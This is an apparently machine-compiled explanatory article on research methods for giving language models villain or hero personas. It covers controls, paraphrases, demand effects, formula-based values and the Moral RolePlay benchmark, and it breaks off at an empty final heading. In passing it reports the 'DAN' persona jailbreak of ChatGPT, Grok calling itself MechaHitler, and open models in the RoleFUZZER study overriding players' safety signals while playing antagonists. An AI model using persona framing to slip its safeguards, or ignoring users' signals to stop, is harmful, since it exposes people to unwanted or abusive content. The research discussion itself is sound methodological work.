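# Villain and hero personas as experimental variables in tests of language models

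## What an ethically labelled persona is and what an experiment with one compares

Villain and hero personas are characters with a stated moral orientation that researchers give to a language model to see how its behaviour changes. The model plays the same game or answers the same questionnaire several times, for example as a ruthless egoist, as a selfless hero and with no persona, and the researchers compare the results. Some want to know whether a chatbot can write a convincing villain. Others use the model as a cheap substitute for human subjects, or hope to learn something about the values it has without a persona.

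### The model and its default character

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a huge amount of internet text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At this stage it is called a "base model" and has no fixed character, but it gets good at inferring who is writing because that helps it predict the next token. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, an introduction for general readers, describes a base model that named the journalist who wrote a new article after being given 143 words of it. The same ability lets a base model continue a villain's speech in character.

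Developers then turn the base model into a chatbot. In early 2022 OpenAI did this by training a model on sample conversations, hiring 40 contractors to rank its replies, and rewarding the kind of reply that ranked well. Such training includes *safety training*, which makes a model helpful, honest and unwilling to do harm. The result is a default character called *the Assistant*, the polite, even-tempered helper that answers when someone types a question into a chat window.

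A *system prompt* is a block of text that a developer places before the conversation and that influences every reply. The first one for ChatGPT began "Assistant is a large language model trained by OpenAI." If the developer writes "You are a cruel young king" instead, the model will usually answer as one, though it sometimes mixes in its default Assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of that default character, includes a test in which Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was told it was a researcher and then asked who it was. Its reply began "I am a researcher", but then denied having any experiences or opinions and mentioned its training data, as the Assistant would.

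### Persona, profile, label, and two meanings of "alignment"

A *persona* is a character that a language model is told, trained or steered to speak and act as. Steering means altering the model's internal activity while it runs. The *profile* is the text that specifies the persona's label, traits, history, goals or rules. The *ethical label* is the part of the profile that states a moral orientation.

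The label can be the whole profile, as in "a bad person", or be spread through a longer description. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, asked models to play Joffrey Baratheon, the boy king of *Game of Thrones*. Their profile mentions his sadistic tendencies and lack of empathy, and lists seven traits, including Cruel, Vain and Childish. The researchers categorised him as a villain, but their prompt template has no slot for that word, so the model has to infer his morals from the description.

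The word "alignment" has two senses in this field, and Yi and colleagues use both in their abstract. They introduce a "moral alignment scale" for characters such as Joffrey, and they attribute models' poor portrayals of villains to the models' "safety alignment". Here *character alignment* means a character's place on a moral scale, and "safety training" refers to what they call "safety alignment".

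### Three moral scales

The best-known scale comes from the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. When the game appeared in 1974, it had a single axis, on which a character was lawful, neutral or chaotic. Players took "lawful" to mean good and "chaotic" to mean evil, and the game's co-creator Gary Gygax conceded that his wording had encouraged this. In *The Meaning of Law and Chaos in Dungeons & Dragons* (1976), he therefore gave good and evil their own axis, since a dictatorship can have strict laws and still be wicked. He counted five alignments at that point: lawful good (paladins), chaotic good (elves), lawful evil (vampires), chaotic evil (demons) and neutral.

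The origin of the other four cells is slightly unclear. The Dungeons & Dragons Lore Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, quotes Gygax recalling decades later that he had worked out all nine when he began the *Monster Manual* in 1976. But readers who went through the printed 1977 book in a forum thread, *The History of Alignment*, found no creature plainly marked neutral good, neutral evil, lawful neutral or chaotic neutral. The complete grid seems to have first appeared in print in the *Players Handbook* of 1978.

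| | Lawful | Neutral | Chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good** | The paladin who protects the weak | The altruist, with no strong view of rules | Robin Hood |
| **Neutral** | The impartial judge | The undecided, or the believer in balance | The free spirit |
| **Evil** | The tyrant who keeps his word | The selfish opportunist | The destroyer |

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, applied this grid to a language model, crossing the nine alignments with four motives to make 36 profiles. They chose it partly because fifty years of play have left its concepts well represented in the text that models learn from, so two words can replace a paragraph of description. But the boundaries between alignments are not always clear. Fans have made a chart that places Batman, fairly plausibly, in all nine, and according to the rules in the D&D SRD's *Alignment*, few people are perfectly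 faithful to their alignment.

Gygax also meant the label to change with the character's behaviour. The referee was to watch what a character did in each week of play and shift its position on the graph to match. In an experiment on a language model, the researcher fixes the label first and then checks whether the model's behaviour fits it.

The second scale has four steps and no place for law and chaos. Yi and colleagues made it for their Moral RolePlay benchmark, a test of how well models portray fictional characters:

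1. Moral paragons are virtuous and altruistic, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
2. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have failings or use questionable methods.
3. Egoists put their own interests above everything else, without necessarily wishing anyone harm.
4. Villains actively seek to hurt people or cause chaos.

This scale has a separate step for selfishness, which the alignment grid never had. Gygax thought self-seeking was neither good nor evil until it affected other creatures. The separate step is useful for studying money games, where the tempting option is usually greedy but rarely cruel.

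The third kind of scale comes from personality psychology. The Dark Factor of Personality, or D, is a readiness to pursue one's own interest at other people's expense, which narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and similar traits have in common. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, wrote five profiles along this scale. D1 starts "You rarely act in ways that harm others", and D5 starts "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests, often at the expense of others". Psychologists have measured D in thousands of people and then watched those people play economic games, so a model's results can be compared with human ones. However, a person's D score summarises the answers that person gave, whereas a model's D5 profile is an instruction. Ferraz and colleagues acknowledge this difference and treat their profiles as stimuli, without claiming to have measured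 a personality.

An experiment can also measure D instead of setting it. In *Behind the Screen* (2024), GPT-4 completed the Dark Factor questionnaire 100 times in each condition. Its average score was 1.87 by default and 4.38 when it was assigned an antagonistic personality.

### What the experiment compares

An experiment gives the same model the same task and changes only the profile. If behaviour then differs by more than chance, the profile caused the difference. Language models suit this design better than people do, because each run can start with no memory of the last one. Ferraz and colleagues ran a thousand separate "agents" per condition for each model and role. Runs with the same prompt can still produce different results, so researchers compare averages.

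In an early experiment, *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) used the system prompt to give ChatGPT 90 personas and found that some made its output up to six times as toxic. Most of the personas were historical figures, but a few were just ethical labels. The prompts mostly invited nasty replies ("Say something bad about…"), and an automated scorer rated the toxicity of each reply from 0 to 1. The average was 0.11 with no persona, 0.06 for "a good person", 0.14 for "a normal person" and 0.62 for "a bad person".

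Three different quantities can come out of such an experiment. One is the *effect of the profile*. Write $\bar{Y}_p$ for the average score under profile $p$, and $\bar{Y}_c$ for the average in a *control condition*, which is a run on the same task with no persona or with a persona that lacks the feature under test. Then

$$\text{effect}(p) = \bar{Y}_p - \bar{Y}_c$$

For "a bad person", the gap is 0.51 against no persona, 0.48 against "a normal person" and 0.56 against "a good person". The gaps are similar here, but each comparison measures something different. "A normal person" carries no instruction to be bad, yet ChatGPT complied with 38% of the hostile requests under that label, compared with 13% when it had no persona. Part of a villain profile's effect may therefore come from taking the model out of the Assistant role rather than from the villainy itself.

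Another quantity is *fidelity*, meaning how closely what the model says and does fits the profile it was given. Someone has to decide what the character would have done and compare the model's behaviour with that, so fidelity can't be measured by subtraction. Either effect or fidelity can be high when the other is low. If the profile describes a patient schemer and the model plays a shouting thug, the effect is large but the fidelity is poor. Yi and colleagues report substitutions much like this. If the choice is between €8 and nothing, the greedy character takes the money and the kind one quite possibly does too, in which case the effect is zero although both portrayals may be faithful.

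The third condition is the *default*, which is what the model does when nobody has assigned it a character. Measuring it still requires a prompt, so a default taken from a single prompt could partly reflect that prompt's wording. Ferraz and colleagues told their baseline agents to use their default reasoning and not to adopt any role, which is itself an instruction about roles. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of the game in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money, varies the wording of its neutral prompts to get a more reliable baseline.

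### The human precedent

Psychologists had already run similar experiments on people. Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut (2009), in *The proteus effect*, describe how people take cues for their behaviour from the look of their avatar, the figure that represents them on screen. Users with taller avatars, for instance, negotiated more aggressively.

*Know Thy Avatar* (Yoon and Vargas, 2014) varied the avatar's morality rather than its height. In the experiment, 194 undergraduates played a five-minute fighting game as Superman, Voldemort or, in the control group, a plain circle. In a seemingly unrelated taste test, each student was then assigned either chocolate or chili sauce to taste and chose how much of it to pour for a future participant, who would supposedly have to eat it all. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Virtual Avatars May Impact Real-World Behavior*, students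 who had played Superman poured nearly twice as much chocolate as chili, while those who had played Voldemort did the reverse. The combination of avatar and food accounted for about 28% of the variance in the amounts poured. That is a large share for five minutes of play, but each of the six combinations had only about 32 students.

A second experiment, with 125 students, compared playing the character with watching someone else play while imagining being the character. Playing had the stronger effect. Oddly, how strongly the students identified with their avatars did not seem to matter. Their identification ratings were middling for both heroes and villains, and did not correlate significantly with what they poured.

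Yoon and Vargas's experiment is only loosely parallel to most experiments on language models. The students had stopped playing before they poured the chili sauce, and nobody had told them to pour as Voldemort would, so Yoon and Vargas were measuring how the role affected the students' own conduct afterwards. In most experiments on language models, the profile still applies during the task, and the model has instructions to act on it. The human equivalent would be to tell a student to pour chili sauce as Voldemort would and then weigh the dish, which would show what the student thinks Voldemort is like but almost nothing about the student.

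### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Researchers use these experiments to ask what a model does *as this character*, and also to ask what the model *itself* values.

The first question matters even if the model is only pretending to be the character. In December 2022, users found that they could get ChatGPT to produce forbidden material by telling it to be "DAN", a persona free to "do anything now". In July 2025, the Grok chatbot on X began calling itself MechaHitler and posting antisemitic comments. Whether Grok was only playing a part made no difference to the people who read the posts, and Understanding AI makes the same point about harmful actions generally. The villain condition is direct evidence for questions of this kind because it shows what a model produces when told to play a villain.

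It is much weaker evidence on the second question, because the researchers asked the model to play a villain. Starace and Soule compare their model to a single actor playing many parts, and nobody judges an actor's morals by one part. People who want to know about the model itself tend to look instead at its default persona, or at where its role-play breaks down. A model that plays heroes well and villains badly might be showing the effect of its safety training, or it might just be bad at playing villains. The default persona isn't neutral evidence either, because developers trained the Assistant into the model as a character too, and theorists disagree about what, if anything, underlies it. GPT-4 scored 4.38 on the dark-trait questionnaire when a researcher asked it to play an antagonist, and 1.87 as the Assistant. Treating even the second score as a measure of GPT-4's own personality requires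 a further argument.

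## Writing the profiles and the control conditions

The longer a villain's profile is, the more details it contains besides the villain's morals, and any of those details could cause the change in the model's behaviour.

### What goes into a profile

A bare label such as "You are a villain" doesn't specify what kind of villain, so the model may play a thug in one run and an embezzler in the next. The results therefore mostly show what the model associates with the word.

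Trait words in a persona often describe the very behaviour that the experiment measures. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) reran classic psychology experiments on language models, including Asch's conformity test, in which several actors give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. Agents described as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others" did not conform. That may reveal nothing about sceptical characters, since the description more or less instructs the agent to disagree. In another task, a scripted peer asked for a costly favour, sometimes after doing the agent a favour first. Agents with a warm, cooperative persona always agreed and sceptical ones almost never did, whether or not the peer had helped them, so the personas hid the effect of the earlier favour that Bose wanted to measure.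 For a villain in a money game, "cruel" is therefore a safer trait than "greedy", which is nearly an instruction on how to play.

A biography adds an age, a job and probably an income. If the villain is a banker and the hero is a nurse, they differ in wealth and education as well as in morals. The simplest fix is to write one biography for both and change only the sentences about morals.

A famous name describes a persona in the fewest words, but it is the hardest part of a profile to control. Joffrey's name also brings in his age, his kingship and how his story ends. If a model playing him does something cruel, it may be working out what such a person would do or just repeating a scene. Bose had the same problem with famous experiments, and replaced the lines in Asch's test with strings of invented symbols. When Llama 3.3 70B had the warm persona and could identify the experiment, it conformed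 in 46% of trials with lines but only 4% with symbols. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the Llama models also made more mistakes with the symbols when they answered alone. Still, it is a good reason to give Joffrey's traits to an invented character as well and see whether the behaviour persists.

A goal, such as finishing with the most points, is separate from morals, because heroes can want to win too. If only the villain's profile mentions winning, that profile may make the model more competitive but not more wicked.

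Explicit orders are the most prescriptive part of a profile because they specify the conduct itself. The malicious player in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), for instance, has orders to use lying and deception if necessary. If such a player lies, the researcher learns that the model follows orders. Given the same order, the model might have lied just as often with no persona or as an honest knight. To find out whether a malicious character lies, the researcher has to describe the malice without mentioning lying.

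### Separating the label from the orders

Sometimes the orders are part of what a researcher wants to study. In that case the researcher can vary them independently of the label, in what is called a 2×2 design. Each label appears with each order, and the wording of the order is identical for both characters. Suppose that a model plays a money game many times in each of the four cells, and that these invented figures are the percentages of rounds in which it exploits its partner:

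| | Order: cooperate | Order: exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **Hero** | 5% | 60% |
| **Villain** | 15% | 95% |

The label effect is the average difference between villain and hero under the same order:

$$\frac{(15-5)+(95-60)}{2} = 22.5 \text{ points}$$

The instruction effect is the average difference between the two orders for the same character:

$$\frac{(60-5)+(95-15)}{2} = 67.5 \text{ points}$$

The interaction is the amount by which the label effect changes from one order to the other:

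$$(95-60)-(15-5) = 25 \text{ points}$$

A study with only two profiles, a hero ordered to cooperate and a villain ordered to exploit, would have found a 90-point difference. Three quarters of that difference comes from the orders, so attributing it all to character would be a mistake.

The interaction may well be the most interesting of these numbers. The label makes a difference of only 10 points when the order is to cooperate but 35 when it is to exploit, largely because the hero often disregards the order to exploit. However, the limits of 0 and 100 percent can create or hide an interaction. If the order to exploit were so forceful that both characters obeyed it in every round, the results would not show the hero's reluctance.

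A third column with the label but no order is usually worth adding, because it shows the effect of the label alone, which neither of the other columns can.

### Control conditions

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| No persona | The model would have behaved this way anyway |
| Neutral persona of equal length | Any character, or any extra text, would have had the same effect |
| Label only | The result needs the description |
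| Description only | The result needs the word "villain" |
| Several paraphrases | The result depends on one choice of words |
| Repeated runs | The result is a fluke of random sampling |

A control with no persona is essential, but the difference between the persona and the control depends heavily on the model. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, had several OpenAI models play a version in which one player moves first. With no persona, GPT-4o cooperated as first mover in 97% of games, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model, did so in 1%. If both models always defected when playing a villain, the persona would therefore lower cooperation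 by 97 percentage points in GPT-4o but by only 1 point in o3-mini.

A neutral persona is needed because having any character can change what a model is willing to do. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. In the version that used real painters' names and announced the experiment, the model refused in 24% of trials with no persona, 2.5% with the warm persona and 1.9% with the sceptical one. The two opposite personas had similar effects, so their traits were probably not the cause. Bose notes that confirming this would require a persona with a name but no traits. The refusals also distort every other comparison, because refused trials are left out of the average allocation.

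It is hard to write a neutral persona, and even the "normal person" of Deshpande and colleagues was not neutral. A clerk who likes gardening might do better, but it would be sensible to use a few such characters in case the model associates gardening with a trait such as generosity.

The label-only and description-only conditions are best used together. If the description produces the whole effect without the word "villain", the label is redundant. But the label may also produce the whole effect on its own, in which case there is no sensible way to attribute a share of the effect to each.

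### Why a thousand runs can count as one case

Lu and colleagues tried two versions of the game's instructions on GPT-4o, the original text for human participants and a version adapted for a machine. After its partner had defected, the model cooperated 95% of the time with the original text and 2% of the time with the adapted one. Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so chance cannot explain the difference. Another 10,000 runs with only one of the texts would not have revealed it.

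This is why paraphrases, rather than runs, are the units for a general claim. A simple model of the error makes the point. Suppose that the average result varies between wordings with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$, and that individual runs with the same wording vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$. With $m$ wordings and $n$ runs of each, the standard error of the overall average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{mn}}$$

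Extra runs of the same wording shrink only the second term. With invented values of 10 points for $\sigma_w$ and 40 for $\sigma_r$, a thousand runs of one wording give a standard error of about 10.1 points, while the same number split evenly across twenty wordings gives about 2.6.

The same reasoning applies to characters and to models. An experiment with Joffrey alone can support a claim only about Joffrey, so a claim about villains requires a sample of them. *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the same persona descriptions produced significantly different response patterns in different models. Only one of the models showed the expected pattern, in which economists are less swayed than laypeople by how a choice is framed.

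*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to validity in this kind of research, lists threats to statistical conclusions, including the treatment of many outputs from one model as independent participants. Bose released 41,904 trials but explicitly declines to count them as independent samples. Bose also cites Pagliaro's study of eleven biases in eight models, in which the choice of wording contributed more uncertainty than run-to-run variation for most biases.

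Paraphrases must keep the same meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made slight changes of wording that greatly changed the meaning, and found notable discrepancies between the models' responses and people's. Researchers should therefore have people check the paraphrases, rather than assume that a small edit preserves the meaning or that a model will respond differently when it doesn't.

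### What the model guesses about the experiment

People who take part in experiments often try to work out what the experimenter hopes to find, and then try to produce it. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called the cues that reveal the hypothesis *demand characteristics*. According to Simply Psychology's *Demand Characteristics In Psychology*, some of Orne's participants kept tearing up paper for hours, to no purpose, because it was part of an experiment.

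As a partial check, Orne also compared hypnotised people with others who were only pretending, and the pretenders fooled even trained hypnotists. If both groups act alike, the cues could account for what the hypnotised group did. Researchers can't make this comparison with a villain prompt, because the model is already pretending. The profile is also an unusually strong cue, since telling a model that it is a villain and then offering it a game with an option to steal leaves little doubt about what the researcher expects.

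Bose ran each task in two ways, once as a routine exercise and once with the name of the experiment in the prompt. In Asch's test with no persona, gpt-oss-120B never conformed in the routine version, but did so in 83% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. In replies where it conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it. The two Llama models hardly changed. Perhaps gpt-oss-120B was producing the behavior expected of a participant, or perhaps it treated the word "conformity" as an instruction. Naming the wrong experiment would help distinguish these explanations, but Bose hasn't yet tried it. An easy precaution in a persona experiment is to keep words like "morality" and "prisoner's dilemma" out of the task, and then to run a version that includes them as a check.

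But hiding the design has a drawback too. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the prices of 40 grocery products. In a proper experiment only the price should change, but when they had the model fill in other details of the scene, raising the price also led it to give higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and for the competing product, in effect moving the shopper to a more expensive shop. Human participants bought less as the price rose, whereas the simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less.

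Gui and Toubia argue that this happens because the prompt is ambiguous. It can be read as a question about what a shopper would do if someone *set* the price to $6, or about what a shopper would do in a place where the price *happens* to be $6. In causal inference notation, these are $P(Y \mid do(D))$ and $P(Y \mid D)$, where $D$ is the price and $Y$ the purchase. The two questions have different answers, so no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt.

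Changing "hero" to "villain" could also change what the model assumes about the rest of the scenario. The model may infer that the partner is a crook too, that the money is stolen, or that everyone in the story betrays everyone else. The measured effect of the label would then include the villain's response to a partner the researcher never described.

Gui and Toubia found that spelling out everything that should stay fixed can backfire. When they included the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than its rival. In another test, they expanded the shoppers' profiles from 14 background variables to 30, and accuracy first improved and then got worse. The extra details made the model respond to things that real shoppers mostly ignore.

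They prefer to tell the model about the design, including that the price is random. This reduced prediction errors by 1% to over 60%, depending on the model. However, the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert who predicts customers, so part of the gain may come from switching from the first person to the third. Their own argument about changing one thing at a time seems to apply here.

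Orne's worry is a reason to hide the experimental design, while Gui and Toubia's is a reason to disclose it. Gui and Toubia could compare their predictions with a survey of about 1,000 people, so they could see that disclosure improved them. Researchers who test a model as a villain usually have no such benchmark, and explaining the whole design might lead the model to act out the hypothesis, as gpt-oss-120B may have done. A reasonable compromise is to disclose the facts that must stay fixed, for example that every player faces the same kind of partner for the same stakes, without mentioning heroes, villains or what the researcher expects of them.

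### Stating values as a formula

Most of these difficulties arise because words have associations. A researcher can avoid some of them by writing the character's values as a formula and training the model to act on it. Lu and colleagues used one called *homo moralis*, from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull:

$$U(x,y) = (1-k)\,\pi(x,y) + k\,\pi(x,x)$$

Here $\pi(x,y)$ is the payoff to a player who does $x$ while the partner does $y$. The second term is what the player would earn if the partner also did $x$. This roughly follows Kant's question about what would happen if everyone acted this way. The weight $k$ sets how much the player cares about that question. When $k$ is 0, the player is purely selfish, and economists call such a player *homo economicus*.

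Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which a player earns 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. (*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) uses the same payoffs.) If the partner cooperates, the player compares

$$U(C,C) = 3(1-k) + 3k = 3 \qquad U(D,C) = 5(1-k) + 1k = 5-4k$$

Cooperation is at least as good when $3 \ge 5-4k$, which means $k \ge 1/2$. If the partner defects, the comparison is

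$$U(C,D) = 0(1-k) + 3k = 3k \qquad U(D,D) = 1(1-k) + 1k = 1$$

and cooperation is at least as good when $k \ge 1/3$.

Under this formula, a player with $k = 0.4$ cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators, the reverse of returning favours. This happens because cooperating loses 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, while the moral term is the same. So the formula doesn't describe kindness, and a researcher who called this player a "hero" would be surprised by its behaviour. The advantage of the formula is that the researcher can calculate this behaviour before running the model.

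Lu and colleagues first tried describing the two characters to GPT-4o in words. They then trained two copies of the model on 400 worked examples each, with $k=0$ for one and $k=0.5$ for the other. Every example contained a set of payoffs, the step-by-step calculation and the best choice. The game was the sequential version, in which a strategy is a plan for both roles, so the thresholds above do not carry over directly. The percentages of players who cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs, were as follows:

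| | Moving first | After partner cooperates | After partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, "rational" prompt | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| GPT-4o, "moral" prompt | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Trained *homo economicus* | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained *homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% |

A selfish player who moves second should never cooperate, because the partner has already chosen. The "rational" prompt failed this test badly, while the trained agent passed it. The trained *homo moralis* also responded to the payoffs. It always returned cooperation in five of the six payoff sets, but only 32% of the time in the sixth, the one set where universal cooperation was not the best rule for everyone. In that set, two cooperators would get 45 each, whereas a defector and a cooperator would get 90 and 10, an average of 50.

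The trained agents did not follow the formula exactly. The trained *homo economicus* always cooperated when it moved first, even though its stated beliefs about its partner made defection the better choice. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too many cases where cooperating first gives the higher payoff. Their estimates of $k$ from behaviour were 0.41 for the moral agent, 0.17 for the selfish one and 0.05 for untrained GPT-4o. On that measure the selfish agent was more Kantian than the model it came from, although the estimate is unreliable when an agent expects its partner to play much as it does.

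Wording still mattered after training. In the trust game, one player can hand over money, which then grows, and the other can return a share or keep it all. A selfish receiver should keep it all. The trained *homo economicus* returned a share 55% of the time in the main test, but only 9% of the time in a version without cues about its identity. Lu and colleagues conclude that identity cues had a limited impact on behaviour, which seems to understate a difference of 46 percentage points.

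They also tested whether the training carried over to other problems. In a simulated market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93, a prompt that stressed long-run profit led pairs of untrained models to charge 1.84 on average. Pairs of selfish agents charged 1.73 and pairs of moral agents 1.64. Each average pools 60 rounds from only three runs, so it is weaker evidence than 60 independent observations would be. In a dilemma about self-driving cars, the selfish agent's willingness to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers to save more pedestrians was 87.5 out of 100 if the other passenger was a coworker and 20 if it was a relative. The moral agent gave about 66 in both cases, but untrained GPT-4o gave 71 and 66, so the moral training can't explain much of that consistency.

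Neither agent is a villain, because setting $k$ to 0 only produces an egoist. A villain's formula would need another term that rewards the player when the partner loses, and a researcher would have to decide how many of its own points the villain would give up to hurt the partner.

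## Checking that the model plays the character it was given

A model may ignore even a well-written profile. If a model with a villain's profile shares its money fairly, sharing might be in character for this villain, or the model might have answered as the Assistant without taking up the part. The researcher can't tell which from the amount shared. A *manipulation check* is a separate test of whether the model took up the assigned profile. The term comes from psychology, where a researcher who shows people a frightening film will also ask whether it frightened them.

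This check matters more for villains than for heroes. The Assistant is already polite and generous, so a model that ignores a hero's profile will still behave roughly as the hero would. If it ignores a villain's profile, it will do nearly the opposite of what the villain would do, and a researcher who doesn't notice will report that playing a villain makes little difference.

Safety training makes it fairly likely that a model won't play a villain as written. It may refuse the part, or soften it so that a blackmailer apologises to his victim. It may also play the villain crudely, as someone who shouts and threatens, which a quick check for hostile language would miss. Asking the model who it is won't catch much either, since a model can name its character and still talk like the Assistant. A better check is a short scene unrelated to the main task, such as one where a shopkeeper hands the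 character too much change.

Models can also fail in opposite directions. In *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026), simulated players put pressure on models playing the antagonist in a game. The profile required the models to be menacing and stay in character, but also to respect safety signals, meaning signs that the player wants to stop or ease off. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, broke character in 73% of conversations, especially when players tried to step outside the game. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, stayed in role but overrode the safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations. Ordinary players would probably see lower rates, because the program searches for player behaviour that makes a model break its profile. Still, a check for menace alone might well pass the two open models, even though they also departed from the profile.

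### Moral RolePlay

Much of the evidence on villains comes from Moral RolePlay, the benchmark with the four-step scale from moral paragons to villains. Yi and colleagues built it from CoSER, a collection of scenes from well-known novels. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rate how complete each scene was, label its emotional tone, and assign every character a moral level and some traits from a list of 77. Removing the less complete scenes left 23,191 scenes and 54,591 character portrayals. Of the portrayals, 23.6% were paragons, 46.3% flawed-but-good characters, 27.5% egoists and only 2.6% villains. The test used 800 characters from 325 scenes, 200 at each moral level.

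The prompt tells the model that it is an expert actor and must keep all of its output in the character's persona and tone. It then gives the character's profile and a scene for the model to continue. Yi and colleagues chose the actor framing to clearly separate the model's default persona from the part, so that a poor portrayal of a villain would be less likely to reflect a refusal to play one.

A *judge model*, which is a language model that scores another model's output, then reads the result. It lists each inconsistency between the portrayal and the character's traits, and gives each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score for the character is

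$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the largest single one, and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term is there because a character who talks more has more chances to slip.

Take an invented swindler who speaks six times. The judge deducts 4 points because he tells a stranger about his plan and 2 because he comforts his victim. His score is

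$$S = 5 - 0.5(6) - 0.1(4) + 0.15(6) = 2.5$$

One more one-point slip would lower his score by 0.5, and four more faultless turns would raise it by 0.6. Most of the differences in the results are about that size or smaller.

Yi and colleagues tested 18 model versions, counting three models twice because they ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They also reran a subset with the prompt in the first person ("You are the character of…") and in the third ("You are playing the role of…"), and compared the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of seven models. The average scores were:

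| | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All model versions | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| First-person prompt | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| Third-person prompt | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
| Reasoning off | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| Reasoning on | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

The gap between paragons and villains is 0.59, or roughly one extra one-point slip per portrayal. Most of it (0.43) is between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. The gap between egoists and villains is only 0.09, which could be due to the choice of characters, since each level uses different ones. So models seem to have at least as much trouble with selfishness as with cruelty. This complicates experiments with money games, which usually call for an egoist.

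Changing the narrative person made almost no difference, and neither did reasoning. Yi and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make models overly cautious, but a fall of 0.02 for villains is very weak evidence for that, and some models' scores rose. With reasoning, the villain score rose from 2.71 to 2.82 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 2.48 to 2.53 for Claude Opus 4.1, but fell from 2.56 to 2.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

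The differences between models are larger. The drop from flawed-but-good characters to egoists ranged from 0.24 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning to 0.65 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. In the villain ranking, GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Zhipu, came first with 2.96 and Qwen3-Max came last with 2.33. This 0.63 difference is slightly larger than the average gap between heroes and villains, so the results of a villain experiment may depend as much on the choice of model as on the villain. A model's ranking as a chatbot is a poor guide to how well it plays villains. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning shared first place on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies, but ranked 14th as a villain.

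The order of models in the middle of the ranking means very little. The models ranked 10th to 16th have average scores within 0.08 points of each other. The standard error of a model's average over 200 villains is about 0.07, if scores vary between characters with a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is a plausible assumption.

### Shouting instead of scheming

Averages don't show how a portrayal fails. Yi and colleagues describe a scene with two villains from a fantasy novel. Maeve is a manipulative, sophisticated queen who wants to enter the tower of Erawan, a paranoid, strategic king. In the novel she changes shape and tries to seduce him, and he turns her down because she is his brother's wife.

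When Claude Opus 4.1 played the scene, Maeve called Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatened to send her back "in pieces". The judge deducted 16 points across the two characters. The largest single deduction, 5 points, was for Maeve giving away the location of a key, when a schemer would have demanded something in return. Yi and colleagues contrast this with GLM-4.6, whose Maeve smiled, hinted at a "memory of home" and probed for weaknesses. That version lost 8 points. Before the bonus for turns, the scoring formula gives Claude's Maeve 0.5 and GLM's 2.6.

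Yi and colleagues think that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than ordinary aggression, so a model playing a wicked character makes it aggressive rather than deceitful. This is plausible, but a model that is bad at planning would also give away the key. They chose this one scene as an illustration, so it can't show how often either model does this.

A crudely played villain is a particular problem for a manipulation check because it can look villainous enough to pass. A researcher testing whether a manipulative character exploits trust will learn little from a model that insults its partner throughout the game, since the partner has no reason to trust it.

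Their analysis of traits supports the same conclusion, but less clearly than they suggest. They averaged the penalties for each of the 77 traits and got 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the highest penalties were for "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52), which all conflict with training in honesty and helpfulness. However, "loyal" had a penalty of at least 3.42 at every moral level. Loyal paragons did slightly worse than manipulative villains (3.43 against 3.39), and it is hard to see why safety training would make loyalty difficult to portray.

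One problem is that each character has several traits, so the penalty for one trait also reflects the others. "Ambitious", for example, carries a penalty of 3.03 in flawed-but-good characters and 3.51 in villains. Traits also don't predict the penalty for a particular villain. Kate, from *East of Eden*, and Lilith, from *City of Glass*, are both malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's penalty is 3.70 and Lilith's is 1.89.

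### Is safety training the cause?

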